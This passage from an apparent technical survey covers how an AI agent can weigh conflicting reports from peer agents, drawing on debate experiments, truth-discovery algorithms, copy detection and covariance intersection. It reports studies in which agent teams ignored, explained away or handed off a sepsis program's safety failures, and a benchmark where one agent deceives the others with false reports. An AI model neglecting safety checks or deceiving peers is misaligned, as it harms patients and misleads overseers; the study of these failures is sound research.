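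Choi and colleagues also prove a theorem that would explain this. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every option and answers at random in proportion to the counts. After each round, it adds one to an option's count for every agent that chose it. Suppose each of five agents starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. On average, three agents will answer correctly and two incorrectly, which raises the counts to 9 and 6 and leaves each agent's chance of answering correctly at 60 percent. A particular debate can drift towards the right answer or the wrong one, but each agent's expected accuracy stays the same, a property that mathematicians call a martingale.

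The theorem assumes that agents only count answers and are never persuaded by arguments, so it cannot show that arguments are useless. The evidence on that comes from experiments, where the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as it would if good arguments had no net advantage over bad ones.

Some groups of agents become less accurate after debating. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B agents. The agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent shared it. The accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent on MMLU. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce the switches from correct to wrong answers.

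Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on common-sense questions but raised it for six of the ten on grade-school mathematics. This is likely because agents can check a step of arithmetic, while an argument about common sense can persuade them just by sounding right. Pappu and colleagues note that in human groups, too, a correct member prevails by demonstrating the solution to the others. The effect of task type is not settled, though. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of ending a debate and found voting better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 percent, and consensus slightly better on knowledge tasks.

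When an agent cannot check an argument, irrelevant qualities of the text, such as its length or tone, can determine which answer the agent accepts. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single hostile peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the receiving agent's accuracy fell. More capable hostile peers also lowered accuracy more, because skill at arguing works for false answers as well as true ones. Wynn and colleagues describe an earlier test by Agarwal and Khanna in which the judging model often chose a false answer defended with confidence and emotion over a true one given calmly.

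An agent's stated confidence is already a poor guide to whether it is correct, and discussion can make it a worse one. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. There is less evidence that models simply follow the latest message. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that speaking order mattered more than anonymity or sampling temperature, but the effect of order was small on five datasets.

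### Checks that no agent makes

Working in a team can also change what agents look for, and so what they report. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a cost limit that made this goal impossible to meet. In some runs one agent did all the work, while in others a project manager divided it among eight coders.

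With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data. If they discovered that it missed patients, they were less likely to try to fix it and more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix removed 84 percent of the average gap between teams and single agents across models. The same behaviour appeared in a second task, a news recommender, but explained less of the gap.

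Each coder in such a team can truthfully report that its module works while the assembled program is dangerous. So an agent that receives eight reports without a warning should not conclude that eight agents looked for a problem. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective approach was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file.

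### Whether stronger models weigh reports better

Many of these experiments used models from 2024, and some evidence suggests the problem may disappear as models improve. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed to a wrong answer from seven peers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for models with 4 billion or fewer. The large models conformed less with each peer that dissented, while small and medium models changed little until the dissenters approached a majority.

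But resistance to wrong reports is only half of good weighing, because a model that ignores everyone also resists them. The results of Weng and colleagues allow a comparison of the two halves:

| Model | Own errors corrected when six peers were right | Own correct answers dropped when six peers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 35.3% |
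| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2 7B followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right, while Llama 3.1 70B mostly ignored its own. The largest model in each family distinguished better between correct and incorrect peers. Part of that difference may be because models are less certain on questions they get wrong, and so are easier to sway on them.

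In the newest results, models have improved mainly at resisting implausible errors. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six frontier models, and none shifted by more than 2 points towards a word with a distant meaning. With ten participants, the models shifted much more towards another word that they sometimes chose themselves, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A receiving agent therefore needs the most help with plausible errors, since it can reject implausible ones unaided.

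Weighing reports badly can do more harm to a more capable agent. If two agents rely equally on a source that is right 70 percent of the time, it helps the one that would be right half the time alone and harms the one that would be right 90 percent of the time. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this pattern across twelve models, where the same evidence improved weaker models and harmed stronger ones. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender.

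### When to use an explicit rule

If the reports reduce to a few possible answers and the operator knows the agents' reliabilities, a program should weigh the reports. It can apply a reliability of 85 percent exactly, while the language models that Guo and colleagues tested barely distinguished good sources from useless ones. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes such a system. Like the Conflict Resolution Tracer, the system estimates each agent's reliability from verified outcomes, but it does so for questions similar to the current one rather than for a whole domain.

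A program cannot tell that two agents answered different questions, or that one of them read an outdated contract. The receiving agent has to read the reports to notice this, and it also has to read any report written in prose with no fixed set of answers. Reading also works better when a report contains evidence that the receiving agent can check. If A quotes a clause that allows termination for convenience, and the clause is in the current contract, A's report should outweigh three unsupported answers of "no".

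Without such evidence, siding with the minority is usually a mistake. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), debates among three agents ended in a two-to-one split on 686 of 1,754 questions. The lone agent was right in 25.5 percent of those splits, so its dissent justifies a check but not overturning the majority by default.

The check should be a separate step, and a program should enforce its result. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic problems together with a proposed solution that broke the rules. Models that correctly rejected the solution when asked to judge it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when asked to solve the problem. Asking the receiving agent to "verify the reports and then answer" may therefore achieve little. It is safer to have the agent judge each answer separately and have the program discard those that fail.

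Presenting the surviving reports carefully can limit the influence of writing style and the number of supporters. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026), the receiving model first compares one argument per distinct answer, so an answer with three supporters appears no more often than an answer with one. The arguments are all rewritten in a similar style. The system then presents the chosen answer as the minority view and asks the model again. The model changed wrong choices more often than right ones, so a change of answer is a useful warning that the first choice may be wrong.

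Further discussion is worthwhile mainly when the initial answer is uncertain. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) used debate to classify how arguments relate to one another. Debate improved predictions that started with low confidence, but it also changed 49 that started with high confidence, and 62 percent of those changes were for the worse.

For the contract, the receiving agent would read the agreement and its amendments, check any clause that A quotes, and find out whether all four agents answered the same question. If that does not settle the matter, a program would add up the weights, using each agent's reliability. The operator must measure these reliabilities on labelled contracts or estimate them without labels.

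## Estimating reliability without an answer key

Even if nobody has checked the accuracy of two agents that disagree about a contract, their reports on other questions can suggest which one to believe. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, give an example with four workers who label images. Workers S and T disagree about an image that the other two did not label. On a second image, T agrees with the other two workers and S disagrees with all three. T therefore looks more reliable, so T's label for the first image is more likely to be right.

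Truth discovery algorithms use this reasoning to estimate true answers and source reliabilities together from conflicting claims, without labels. Sources that are often right deserve trust, and claims backed by trusted sources are probably right. Each estimate depends on the other, so most methods start with a guess and then update the two in turn.

The oldest method comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make errors in compiling patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. Computer scientists later used this method to combine labels from online workers. Yin, Han and Yu (2007) applied the same principle to websites with an algorithm called TruthFinder. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) compares fourteen methods. A later survey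 by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorts the field partly by whether sources are independent.

All these methods need a log in which the same agents answered many of the same questions. Four reports on one contract are not enough, but a year of reports on other contracts might be.

### Dawid and Skene's alternating updates

In the simplest version of Dawid and Skene's model, each agent has a single reliability $p_i$, whatever the question or the true answer. This is called the one-coin model because each agent is right or wrong as if by the toss of one biased coin. Like the optimal weighted vote, the model assumes that errors are conditionally independent and spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes conditional independence as the model's key assumption and says that the model, though a simplification, has proved very useful.

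The weighted vote starts from known reliabilities, but here the estimator has to find them. It usually begins by scoring every agent against the majority answer to each question. It then repeats two steps, which *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives for the one-coin model.

In the first step, the estimator treats its current reliabilities as correct and computes the probability $q_j(\ell)$ that $\ell$ is the true answer to question $j$:

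$$q_j(\ell)\;\propto\prod_{i\text{ answered }\ell}p_i\;\times\prod_{i\text{ answered otherwise}}\frac{1-p_i}{K-1}.$$

This is the weighted vote again, expressed as a probability. In the second step, the estimator treats those probabilities as correct and updates each agent's reliability. If $z_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s answer to question $j$, the new reliability is the average probability of the agent's answers over all $n$ questions:

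$$p_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}q_j(z_{ij}).$$

An agent thus gets nearly full credit for an answer that is almost certainly right and half credit for one that is a toss-up.

Suppose three independent agents answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. On average, they all agree on 510 questions. Agent 1 stands alone on 110, agent 2 on 150 and agent 3 on 230. The estimator sees only these counts, and its estimates develop as follows:

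| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round of updates | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After five rounds | 88.6% | 81.0% | 70.4% |
| True reliability | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Scoring against the majority overstates the weaker agents' reliability, because each agent's own vote helps to decide the majority. The updates correct this error, but they take about a dozen rounds to bring all three estimates within half a percentage point of the truth, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure."

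In this pool, the recovered weights give the same answers as a majority vote, since agents 2 and 3 together just outweigh agent 1. But the weights also show which answers are doubtful. The majority is right 94 percent of the time when agent 3 is the lone dissenter, but only 51 percent of the time when agent 1 is, so the questions to check are the ones where agent 1 dissents alone.

The updates can also settle on a poor estimate if they start from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a starting estimate from how often workers agree. They prove that, with enough workers and questions, a single round of updates from there is enough to recover every answer with high probability. In practice, starting from the majority vote worked about as well. They tested both on labels from human workers, and the version that starts from the majority vote had these error rates:

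| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 26.9% | 15.7% |

Three other label-free methods each did worse than majority vote on at least two of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect these methods rely on idealised assumptions that the data did not meet. Dawid–Skene also makes strong assumptions, but human workers who label images separately are probably closer to independent than agents that share a base model.

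The full Dawid–Skene model gives each agent a confusion matrix, so it can represent an agent that leans towards "yes," though it requires more data. Zhang and colleagues get a starting estimate for the one-coin model by comparing pairs of workers, but for confusion matrices they have to compare three groups at once.

### TruthFinder and CRH

TruthFinder uses simpler formulas. A website's trust is the average confidence of the claims it makes. If websites with trust $t_1, t_2, \dots$ make the same claim, its basic confidence is $1-(1-t_1)(1-t_2)\cdots$, the probability that at least one of them is right if they err independently. Two sites with trust 0.9 give a claim a confidence of 0.99, and two with trust 0.5 give it 0.75. But two agents that are right half the time on yes-or-no questions provide no evidence. The formula makes more sense on the web, where a question may have dozens of wrong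 answers and two sites are unlikely to give the same one by chance.

TruthFinder also lets similar claims support each other. In an example from Li and colleagues, sources give a patient's height as 175, 176 and 185 centimetres. Evidence for 175 is also evidence for 176, but the one-coin model would treat all three heights as equally different.

CRH, short for Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data, defines the best answers as those that minimise a total penalty. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, penalise each source for the distance between its claims and the estimated truths, and multiply the penalty by the source's weight. For a category, the distance is 0 if the claim matches and 1 if it does not. For a number, it can grow with the size of the error. CRH also alternates between two steps.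 With the weights fixed, it chooses the truths that minimise the penalty. With the truths fixed, it gives source $k$ the weight

$$w_k=-\ln\frac{L_k}{\sum_{k'}L_{k'}},$$

where $L_k$ is the source's total distance from the truths. If three sources account for 10, 20 and 70 percent of the total distance, their weights are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.36. These weights are relative, so adding a very bad source raises everyone else's. In practice, the developers divide by the largest $L$ instead of the sum, which gives the worst source a weight of zero.

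CRH can estimate a source's reliability from several kinds of data at once. In the developers' example, three databases list the city and height of five people. Two databases place Joe in New York and one places him in Washington, but CRH selects Washington. It gives that database a high weight partly because its heights are the middle value for four of the five people. Similarly, the notice periods and fee amounts an agent reports could help to estimate how well it reads contracts, but only if a single measure of reliability fits all three.

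### How agreement reveals reliability

It may seem surprising that reports can reveal accuracy when no one knows the answers. For yes-or-no questions, the reason is a short calculation. Agents $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j),$$

which rearranges to

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

The quantity $2p-1$ measures how far an agent is above chance. It is 0 for an agent that guesses by coin toss and 1 for an agent that is always right. The formula implies that two accurate agents agree often and that no agent agrees with a coin-tosser more than half the time.

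One agreement rate cannot separate two reliabilities. A rate of 0.74 fits agents that are right 90 and 80 percent of the time, but it also fits one that is always right and another that is right 74 percent of the time. With three agents, there are three rates for three unknowns. Suppose the rates are 0.74 for agents 1 and 2, 0.66 for agents 1 and 3, and 0.62 for agents 2 and 3. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only agent 1:

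$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,\qquad p_1=0.9.$$

The same steps give 0.8 for agent 2 and 0.7 for agent 3. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to start their updates, in a form that also covers questions with $K$ options:

$$a_{ij}-\frac1K=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p_i-\frac1K\right)\left(p_j-\frac1K\right).$$

With two options, however, the square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8. Agents that are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree at the same rates, because reversing every answer leaves agreement unchanged, so the reports alone don't show which set of reliabilities is correct. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers use to choose between them: every worker does at least as well as chance, the workers do so on average, or one particular worker does. The last is the weakest assumption. If an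 operator can show on a few labelled questions that agent 1 does better than chance, the agreement rates determine the other two reliabilities.

The formula also works for an agent that does worse than chance. An agent that is right 20 percent of the time agrees with good agents less than half the time, so the formula estimates its reliability correctly and the weighted vote can give it a negative weight.

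### When two agents are copies

Now let agent 3 be an exact copy of agent 2. Both are right 70 percent of the time. Agent 1 is independent of them and right 90 percent of the time. Agents 2 and 3 always agree, and each agrees with agent 1 on 66 percent of questions. The formula gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.32\times0.32}{1}=0.1024,\qquad p_1=0.66,$$

and for each copy

$$(2p_2-1)^2=\frac{0.32\times1}{0.32}=1,\qquad p_2=1.$$

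The copies appear perfect, and agent 1, the best agent, appears to be right only 66 percent of the time. A weighted vote that uses these estimates always follows the copies, so it is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for following agent 1 alone.

Only the independence premise fails here. All three agents do better than chance, their reliabilities are stable, and the calculation used exact agreement rates. A longer log would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The alternating updates do no better, because the copies win every majority vote. The initial scoring therefore puts the copies at 100 percent and agent 1 at 66 percent, and later rounds don't change those scores.

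The receiving agent can't tell from the reports that these estimates are wrong, because two independent agents that are always right and a third that is right 66 percent of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement. In the contract example, if B, C and D are copies, the same calculation puts their accuracy at 100 percent and A's at 64 percent, so the receiving agent would accept "no" with complete confidence.

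Partial copying is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose agent 3 copies agent 2 on some share of questions, chosen at random, and otherwise answers independently with 70 percent reliability:

| Share copied | Estimate for agent 1 (true value 90%) | Estimate for agents 2 and 3 (true value 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% |
| 20% | 78% | 79% |
| 50% | 71% | 88% |
| 100% | 66% | 100% |

Once agent 3 copies on more than about 19 percent of questions, the formula ranks both weak agents above the strong one. Correlated errors have the same effect even without copying, because the formula uses only agreement rates, so extra agreement raises its accuracy estimates.

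A fourth agent can help expose copying, because four agents have six agreement rates but only four reliabilities. If agents 2 and 3 are copies, and agents 1 and 4 are independent of them and of each other, no set of reliabilities will fit all six rates. But the misfit alone does not show whether agents 2 and 3 are dependent or agents 1 and 4 are. Copy detection adds evidence from shared mistakes. No label-free rule can detect an error that every agent shares, because the agents then agree.

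Wang and colleagues note that methods that assume independent sources are easier to use but suit only limited settings, because sources often copy each other. The evidence that agents on different base models make the same mistakes suggests that agent pipelines will often violate the assumption too.

### What else has to hold

Even when agents are independent, the formula can misestimate their reliability if it varies between questions. The formula assumes what Li and colleagues call source consistency, meaning that a source is equally likely to be right about everything. Take three agents like those in Ai and colleagues' example, which are right 85 percent of the time because they always answer easy questions correctly and toss coins on the hard ones. Each pair agrees on 85 percent of questions, so the formula gives all three a reliability of 92 percent. This estimate is too high because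 the agents find the same questions easy, and so agree more often than they would if each were 85 percent reliable on every question.

Reliability can also change over time. Updating an agent's underlying model distorts these estimates, just as it distorts a labelled track record, so the operator should start a new log after each update.

The log must also contain enough questions. For the agents with reliabilities of 90, 80 and 70 percent, the estimate of agent 1's reliability has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 with 1,000. With labels, the standard errors would be 3 points and 1 point, so an operator without labels needs about seven times as many questions to estimate agent 1's reliability as precisely. The number of questions needed rises steeply as agents get closer to chance. In the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove, halving the third-best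 agent's margin over guessing multiplies that number by at least 64.

Li and colleagues point out that many sources make only one or two claims, too few to estimate their reliability. Subagents that exist for a single task have the same problem. An operator could instead keep a single record for all subagents with the same base model and instructions, provided they perform similarly.

Estimating reliability from agreement usually also requires most of the agents to be better than chance. Suppose two agents are right 80 percent of the time and three are right 25 percent of the time, all independently. The same agreement rates would occur if the two were right 20 percent of the time and the three 75 percent. The true average accuracy is 47 percent and the reversed one is 53 percent, so an estimator that assumes the average is above one half picks the reversed solution and rates the wrong agents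 as reliable. This could happen if the three inaccurate agents had instructions that misdefine "termination for convenience."

With more options, a method that starts from the majority can fail even when no source is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues cite a task in which 18 systems extracted facts from text, and 62 percent of the true answers came from only one or two of them. They recommend starting from a few labelled answers or a trusted outside source. Even a small set of labels improved results in the studies they review.

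### What no truth-discovery rule can satisfy

Singleton and Booth ask which properties a truth-discovery rule can have whatever the data look like. They study rules that rank sources by trustworthiness and claims by believability, and they consider four requirements:

- Coherence: a source with more believable claims ranks higher, and so does a claim with more trustworthy sources. This applies only when one can pair up the two sets of claims, or of sources, so that one set is never worse and is better at least once.
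- Symmetry: the rankings do not depend on the names of sources, claims or questions.
- Monotonicity: an extra supporter always improves a claim's position.
- Per-object independence: the ranking of answers to a question depends only on the reports about that question.

Singleton and Booth prove that no rule can meet all four, and the image-labelling example from the start of this section shows why. On the first image, S and T each have one vote for their label. Under per-object independence, the rule must ignore the second image when ranking these labels, so by symmetry they tie. On the second image, T's label has three supporters and S's has one, so by symmetry and monotonicity T's label ranks higher. T's claims are therefore as believable as S's on the first image and more believable on the second. By coherence, T is then more trustworthy than S, so T's label for the first image must rank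 above S's, which contradicts the tie.

Majority vote meets every requirement except coherence. Singleton and Booth instead give up per-object independence, because truth discovery is meant to learn about a source from its other answers. As a result, an agent's answers about one contract can change the verdict on another. An attacker could therefore build trust by answering easy questions correctly, then use that trust to mislead on an important one.

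Even the modest requirement of symmetry limits what any label-free rule can learn from a small log. Li and colleagues' survey illustrates truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 2 place George Washington's birth in Virginia, and source 3 in Maryland. Sources 1 and 3 place Barack Obama's in Kenya, and source 2 in Hawaii. On Abraham Lincoln, John Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt, sources 2 and 3 agree against source 1, and on Mahatma Gandhi all three differ. In the survey's table, truth discovery correctly selects Virginia and Hawaii. But swapping sources 2 and 3, along with the questions about Washington and Obama, leaves the pattern of claims unchanged, so a symmetric rule that selects Virginia must also select Kenya. To get both birthplaces right, it would need outside information or a lucky tie-break.

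Some established algorithms fail even requirements that do not conflict. One of these, Sums, sets a source's trust to the total believability of its claims and a claim's believability to the total trust of its sources. After each round, it divides all the scores by the largest one. *An Axiomatic Approach to Truth Discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2020) traces one of the algorithm's failures to that division. If one group of agents works only on contracts and another only on medical records, reports about the records should not affect the ranking of the contract agents. Under Sums they can. If the medical group is larger, dividing by its scores can shrink the contract agents' scores towards zero until they all tie. Removing the division and suitably changing how the algorithm decides its final ranking fixes the problem.

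Sums also violates monotonicity, but whether that is a fault depends on the sources. Singleton and Booth assume that sources neither collude nor copy one another, and that even the least trustworthy source provides some evidence for its claims. If C only repeats B's answer, C's support should not make that answer more believable. When some sources copy others, the receiving agent needs a rule that violates monotonicity, and it has to know which reports are repeats.

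## Repeated and copied reports

When one agent copied another, label-free estimates rated the copies above the best agent in the pool. Reports become dependent in this way whenever one agent repeats what another told it, as C would if it read B's report on the contract and passed on the same "no." Reports from two agents that read the same document are also dependent, though more weakly, because any error in the document reaches both. Agents that share no messages or documents can still err together because their models were trained alike, but a record of who read what would not show that.

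Websites have the same problem. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites two false reports that spread from source to source: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

Two agents that read the same document still provide some separate evidence, since one may notice what the other missed. Suppose a copy of the contract is up to date with probability 0.9, an outdated copy gives the opposite answer, and each agent reads its copy correctly 80 percent of the time. If several agents answer "no," they multiply the odds on "no" by these factors:

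| Agents answering "no" | Each has a separately obtained copy | All read the same copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| Any number | no limit | less than 9 |

When agents all read the same copy, the odds can never exceed the 9 to 1 odds that the copy is current. Confirming that it is current would raise the factor for three agents from 7.9 to 64, higher than any number of extra readers could raise it.

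### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Often there is no record of who copied whom. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, infer copying from the answers that sources give. Two good sources share many right answers even when neither copies, because each question has only one right answer. They rarely share a wrong answer by chance, because there are many ways to be wrong, so shared wrong answers suggest copying.

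Suppose two agents are each wrong 20 percent of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one agent is a copier, it copies the other on 80 percent of questions and answers the rest independently.

| The two answers | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40.2 |
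| Different | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared wrong answer multiplies them by 40.2. If the agents share $t$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones and differ on $d$ questions, then

$$\frac{P(\text{copying}\mid\text{answers})}{P(\text{independent}\mid\text{answers})}=\frac{P(\text{copying})}{P(\text{independent})}\times1.2^{\,t}\times40.2^{\,f}\times0.2^{\,d}.$$

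An agreement rate alone is not enough to judge how likely copying is. For example, if two pairs of agents each agree on eight questions out of ten, and each pair has a 20 percent prior probability of copying, that probability falls to 4 percent for a pair whose eight shared answers are all right and rises to 98 percent for a pair with two wrong answers among the eight.

Yes-or-no questions provide much weaker evidence, because there is only one way to be wrong. A shared wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2, and the second pair's probability is only 35 percent. An operator who wants to find out whether C copies B should therefore compare details such as notice periods, clause numbers and fee amounts. If both agents report a notice period of 54 days when the contract says 45, one probably copied the other.

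This comparison requires knowing which answers are wrong, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating the right answers and estimating who copies whom. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all five, but sources 4 and 5 copy source 3, with a few changes, and majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. At first, the method puts the probability of copying between sources 1 and 2 at 87 percent, because they agree on three researchers. Once it has estimated the right answers, this probability falls to 18 percent, because all three shared answers appear to be right. Copying among sources 3, 4 and 5 still appears likely, because they share wrong answers. The method then gets four employers right, and a version that also estimates each source's reliability gets all five.

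The method has to check for copies from the first round. If it started with an ordinary vote, the copies could win, and their shared mistakes would then look like shared correct answers.

A suspected copy still gets part of a vote. The first source's vote counts fully, and each later source's vote is multiplied by $1-cP$ for every earlier source it may have copied, where $P$ is the probability of dependence between the two and $c$ is the share of its answers that a copier copies. If $c$ is 0.8 and $P$ is 0.4 for every pair among B, C and D, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46. With a weight of 0.85 per full vote, the total for "no" is 1.82, just above A's 1.73 for "yes", so "no" wins. If $P$ is 0.5, the total for "no" drops to 1.66 and "yes" wins.

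Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Estimating reliability only | 79% |
| Detecting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Being copied was not a sign of accuracy. A majority vote among the ten most-copied bookstores was right on only 58 percent of the books. In simulations with many copiers, methods that estimated the reliability of sources but ignored copying did worse than majority vote.

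Copy detection is also slow on large collections. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that it can make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower. This hardly matters for a pool of 12 agents, which has only 66 pairs to compare. A more likely obstacle is that the log contains too few shared mistakes to detect copying.

The method can also mistake a common misconception for copying. If two models independently misread the same unusual clause, the error looks copied. Dong and colleagues describe an extension that treats sharing a wrong answer as weaker evidence of copying when that answer is common. The confusion does little harm when an agent is weighing reports, because a shared misconception should not count twice either. It matters more if the operator tries to fix the problem by stopping the agents from communicating, which would not prevent errors they make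 independently.

Deliberate copiers can avoid detection by varying their answers to other questions. In one simulation, 25 sources gave a true answer, and 1,000 sources that copied a single liar on everything could not overturn it. When the copiers answered at random half the time on other questions, six false sources were enough to overturn it.

### Double counting

Repetition also makes numerical estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose B and C each estimate the cost of ending the contract, in thousands of dollars, and each estimate has a variance of 4, which corresponds to a typical error of about $2,000. If their errors are independent, the receiving agent can add the reciprocals of the variances:

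$$\frac1V=\frac14+\frac14=\frac12,\qquad V=2.$$

The average of the two estimates then has a typical error of about $1,400. But if C just relays B's estimate, the average equals B's estimate and its variance is still 4. A receiving agent that assumes independence would claim twice the precision it has. If the errors are partly correlated, with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $2(1+\rho)$, or 3 for a correlation of one half.

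Loops make the problem worse. Suppose C sends B's estimate back to B, and B treats it as new and combines it with its own estimate. B's claimed variance falls from 4 to 2, then to 1 after a second round trip and 0.5 after a third, though nobody has looked at the contract again. Engineers who combine sensor readings call this "data incest" (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, *Decentralized Data Fusion*). In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), Leonardos and Daniilidis compare it to a rumour spreading through a social network.

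### Covariance intersection

If the receiving agent knew the correlation, it could correct for it. Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997 for cases where it does not. For single numbers with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$, the rule is

$$\frac1V=\frac{\omega}{V_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{V_2},\qquad 0\le\omega\le1.$$

The combined estimate weights the two reports by the same two terms. The formula differs from the one for independent estimates only in the factors $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, which add up to 1, so the rule never counts more than one full report's worth of evidence. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that the rule's claimed variance is never smaller than the true variance, whatever the correlation, provided that neither source understates its own variance.

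The receiving agent chooses $\omega$ to make the claimed variance as small as possible. With two variances of 4, every choice of $\omega$ gives 4. With variances of 1 and 4, the smallest result is 1, at $\omega=1$, which discards the second estimate. For single numbers, covariance intersection therefore selects the more precise source.

This loses little in this example. If the errors were independent, combining the estimates optimally would reduce the variance only from 1 to 0.8. At a correlation of one half, the best combination gives the second estimate no weight. The loss is greatest when many equally good sources are independent. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the rule's results as pessimistic because the rule treats all sources as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they have.

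Covariance intersection is more useful when a report contains several numbers. Suppose the total cost is a termination fee plus a legal bill. B's estimates have a variance of 1 for the fee and 4 for the bill, while C's have a variance of 4 for the fee and 1 for the bill. Each agent's two errors are independent of each other, but the correlation between B's errors and C's is unknown. B's total has a variance of 5. Adding B's fee to C's bill could give a variance as high as 4, if the two errors are perfectly correlated. Covariance intersection combines all four estimates and guarantees a variance of at most 3.2.

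Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no rule can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a better rule may exist. Leonardos and Daniilidis offer a less conservative rule.

The condition that sources must not understate their variance is the hardest for language-model agents to meet, because they are usually overconfident. A rule that keeps the most precise source will select whichever agent claims the smallest error, so the operator should estimate the variances from labelled results instead. Yes-or-no reports have no variance, but counting B, C and D as a single report applies the same caution to votes.

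### A false report after its source has left

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies how a false report spreads through a group in which no agent has all the evidence. Each of its 120 stories follows an object as characters move it from place to place. Five agents on the same base model play the characters and must work out where the object ended up. Each agent knows only what its own character did or saw.

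In one story, a turnip moves from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move, and Lucas can't be sure it was the last because he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Mason truthfully reports seeing the turnip go into the bottle, but his report is out of date. The four agents other than Hannah can work out the whole sequence by combining their evidence, as the four honest agents can in every other story.

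Each story has an honest version and a deceptive one. Hannah reports what she saw in the honest version, but in the deceptive version she falsely says that the turnip later went back into the bottle. In other stories, the deceiver instead claims to have watched for longer than it did or presents an old message as the latest news.

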